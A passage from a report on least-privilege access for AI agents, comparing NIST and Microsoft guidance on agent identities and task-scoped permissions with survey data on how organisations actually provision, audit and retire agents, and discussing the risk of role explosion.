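Official standards needed little change to cover agents. Wu and colleagues point out that NIST's definition of least privilege already includes "processes acting on behalf of users". Under that definition, an agent that works for an employee should have only the access its assigned task requires, but the definition does not specify how to achieve this.

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends giving each agent a permanent identity and a small baseline of access, then adding permissions for particular tasks and withdrawing them automatically afterwards. The permanent identity lets organisations trace what the agent has done over its lifetime, while the temporary permissions limit what it can do at any moment. Noyan's alternative, a new agent for every task, would prevent permission creep more thoroughly but leave many more identities to record.

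The surveys suggest that most organisations are some way from following this advice:

| Microsoft's advice | What surveys found |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity | 36% used dedicated identities (Baron); 54.5% required and enforced unique ones (EMA) |
| Name an owner for each agent | 15% had owners for more than three-quarters of their agents (Zenity) |
| Grant only what each task needs | 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege (EMA) |
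| Check authorisation at every step | 34.2% checked when the agent tried to act (EMA) |
| Record every action and the authority for it | 49% could see and audit every action (Illumio) |
| Plan how to retire agents | 21% had a formal process (Token Security) |

The two figures on identities differ partly because EMA asked about rules and Baron asked about practice. Only 3% of EMA's respondents said their agents shared or inherited credentials, whereas 43% of Baron's said agents used shared accounts. Some teams may not follow a rule requiring unique identities when they set up agents, and the leaders who answered EMA's survey may not know about these exceptions.

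Following Microsoft's advice would also take a lot of work. Microsoft recommends creating roles for the smallest meaningful pieces of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", and limiting where each role applies, which data it covers and which operations it allows. A company with 30 such tasks, ten sites and three levels of data sensitivity could need up to 900 roles before it separated reading from writing. Many of those combinations would never occur, and rules based on attributes could replace some of the others. But somebody would still have to define the remaining roles and, as Microsoft also recommends, review them regularly.

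There are no good public figures on how many roles companies have created for agents, so it is too early to tell whether agents are causing role explosion. Strata's survey found only that organisations expected to have more agents. In autumn 2025, 58% estimated they had between 1 and 100, and 31% expected to have between 101 and 500 a year later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. If a company gave each of 500 agents its own role, it would have 500 new roles to maintain. If the agents shared roles instead, they would get more permissions they didn't need.
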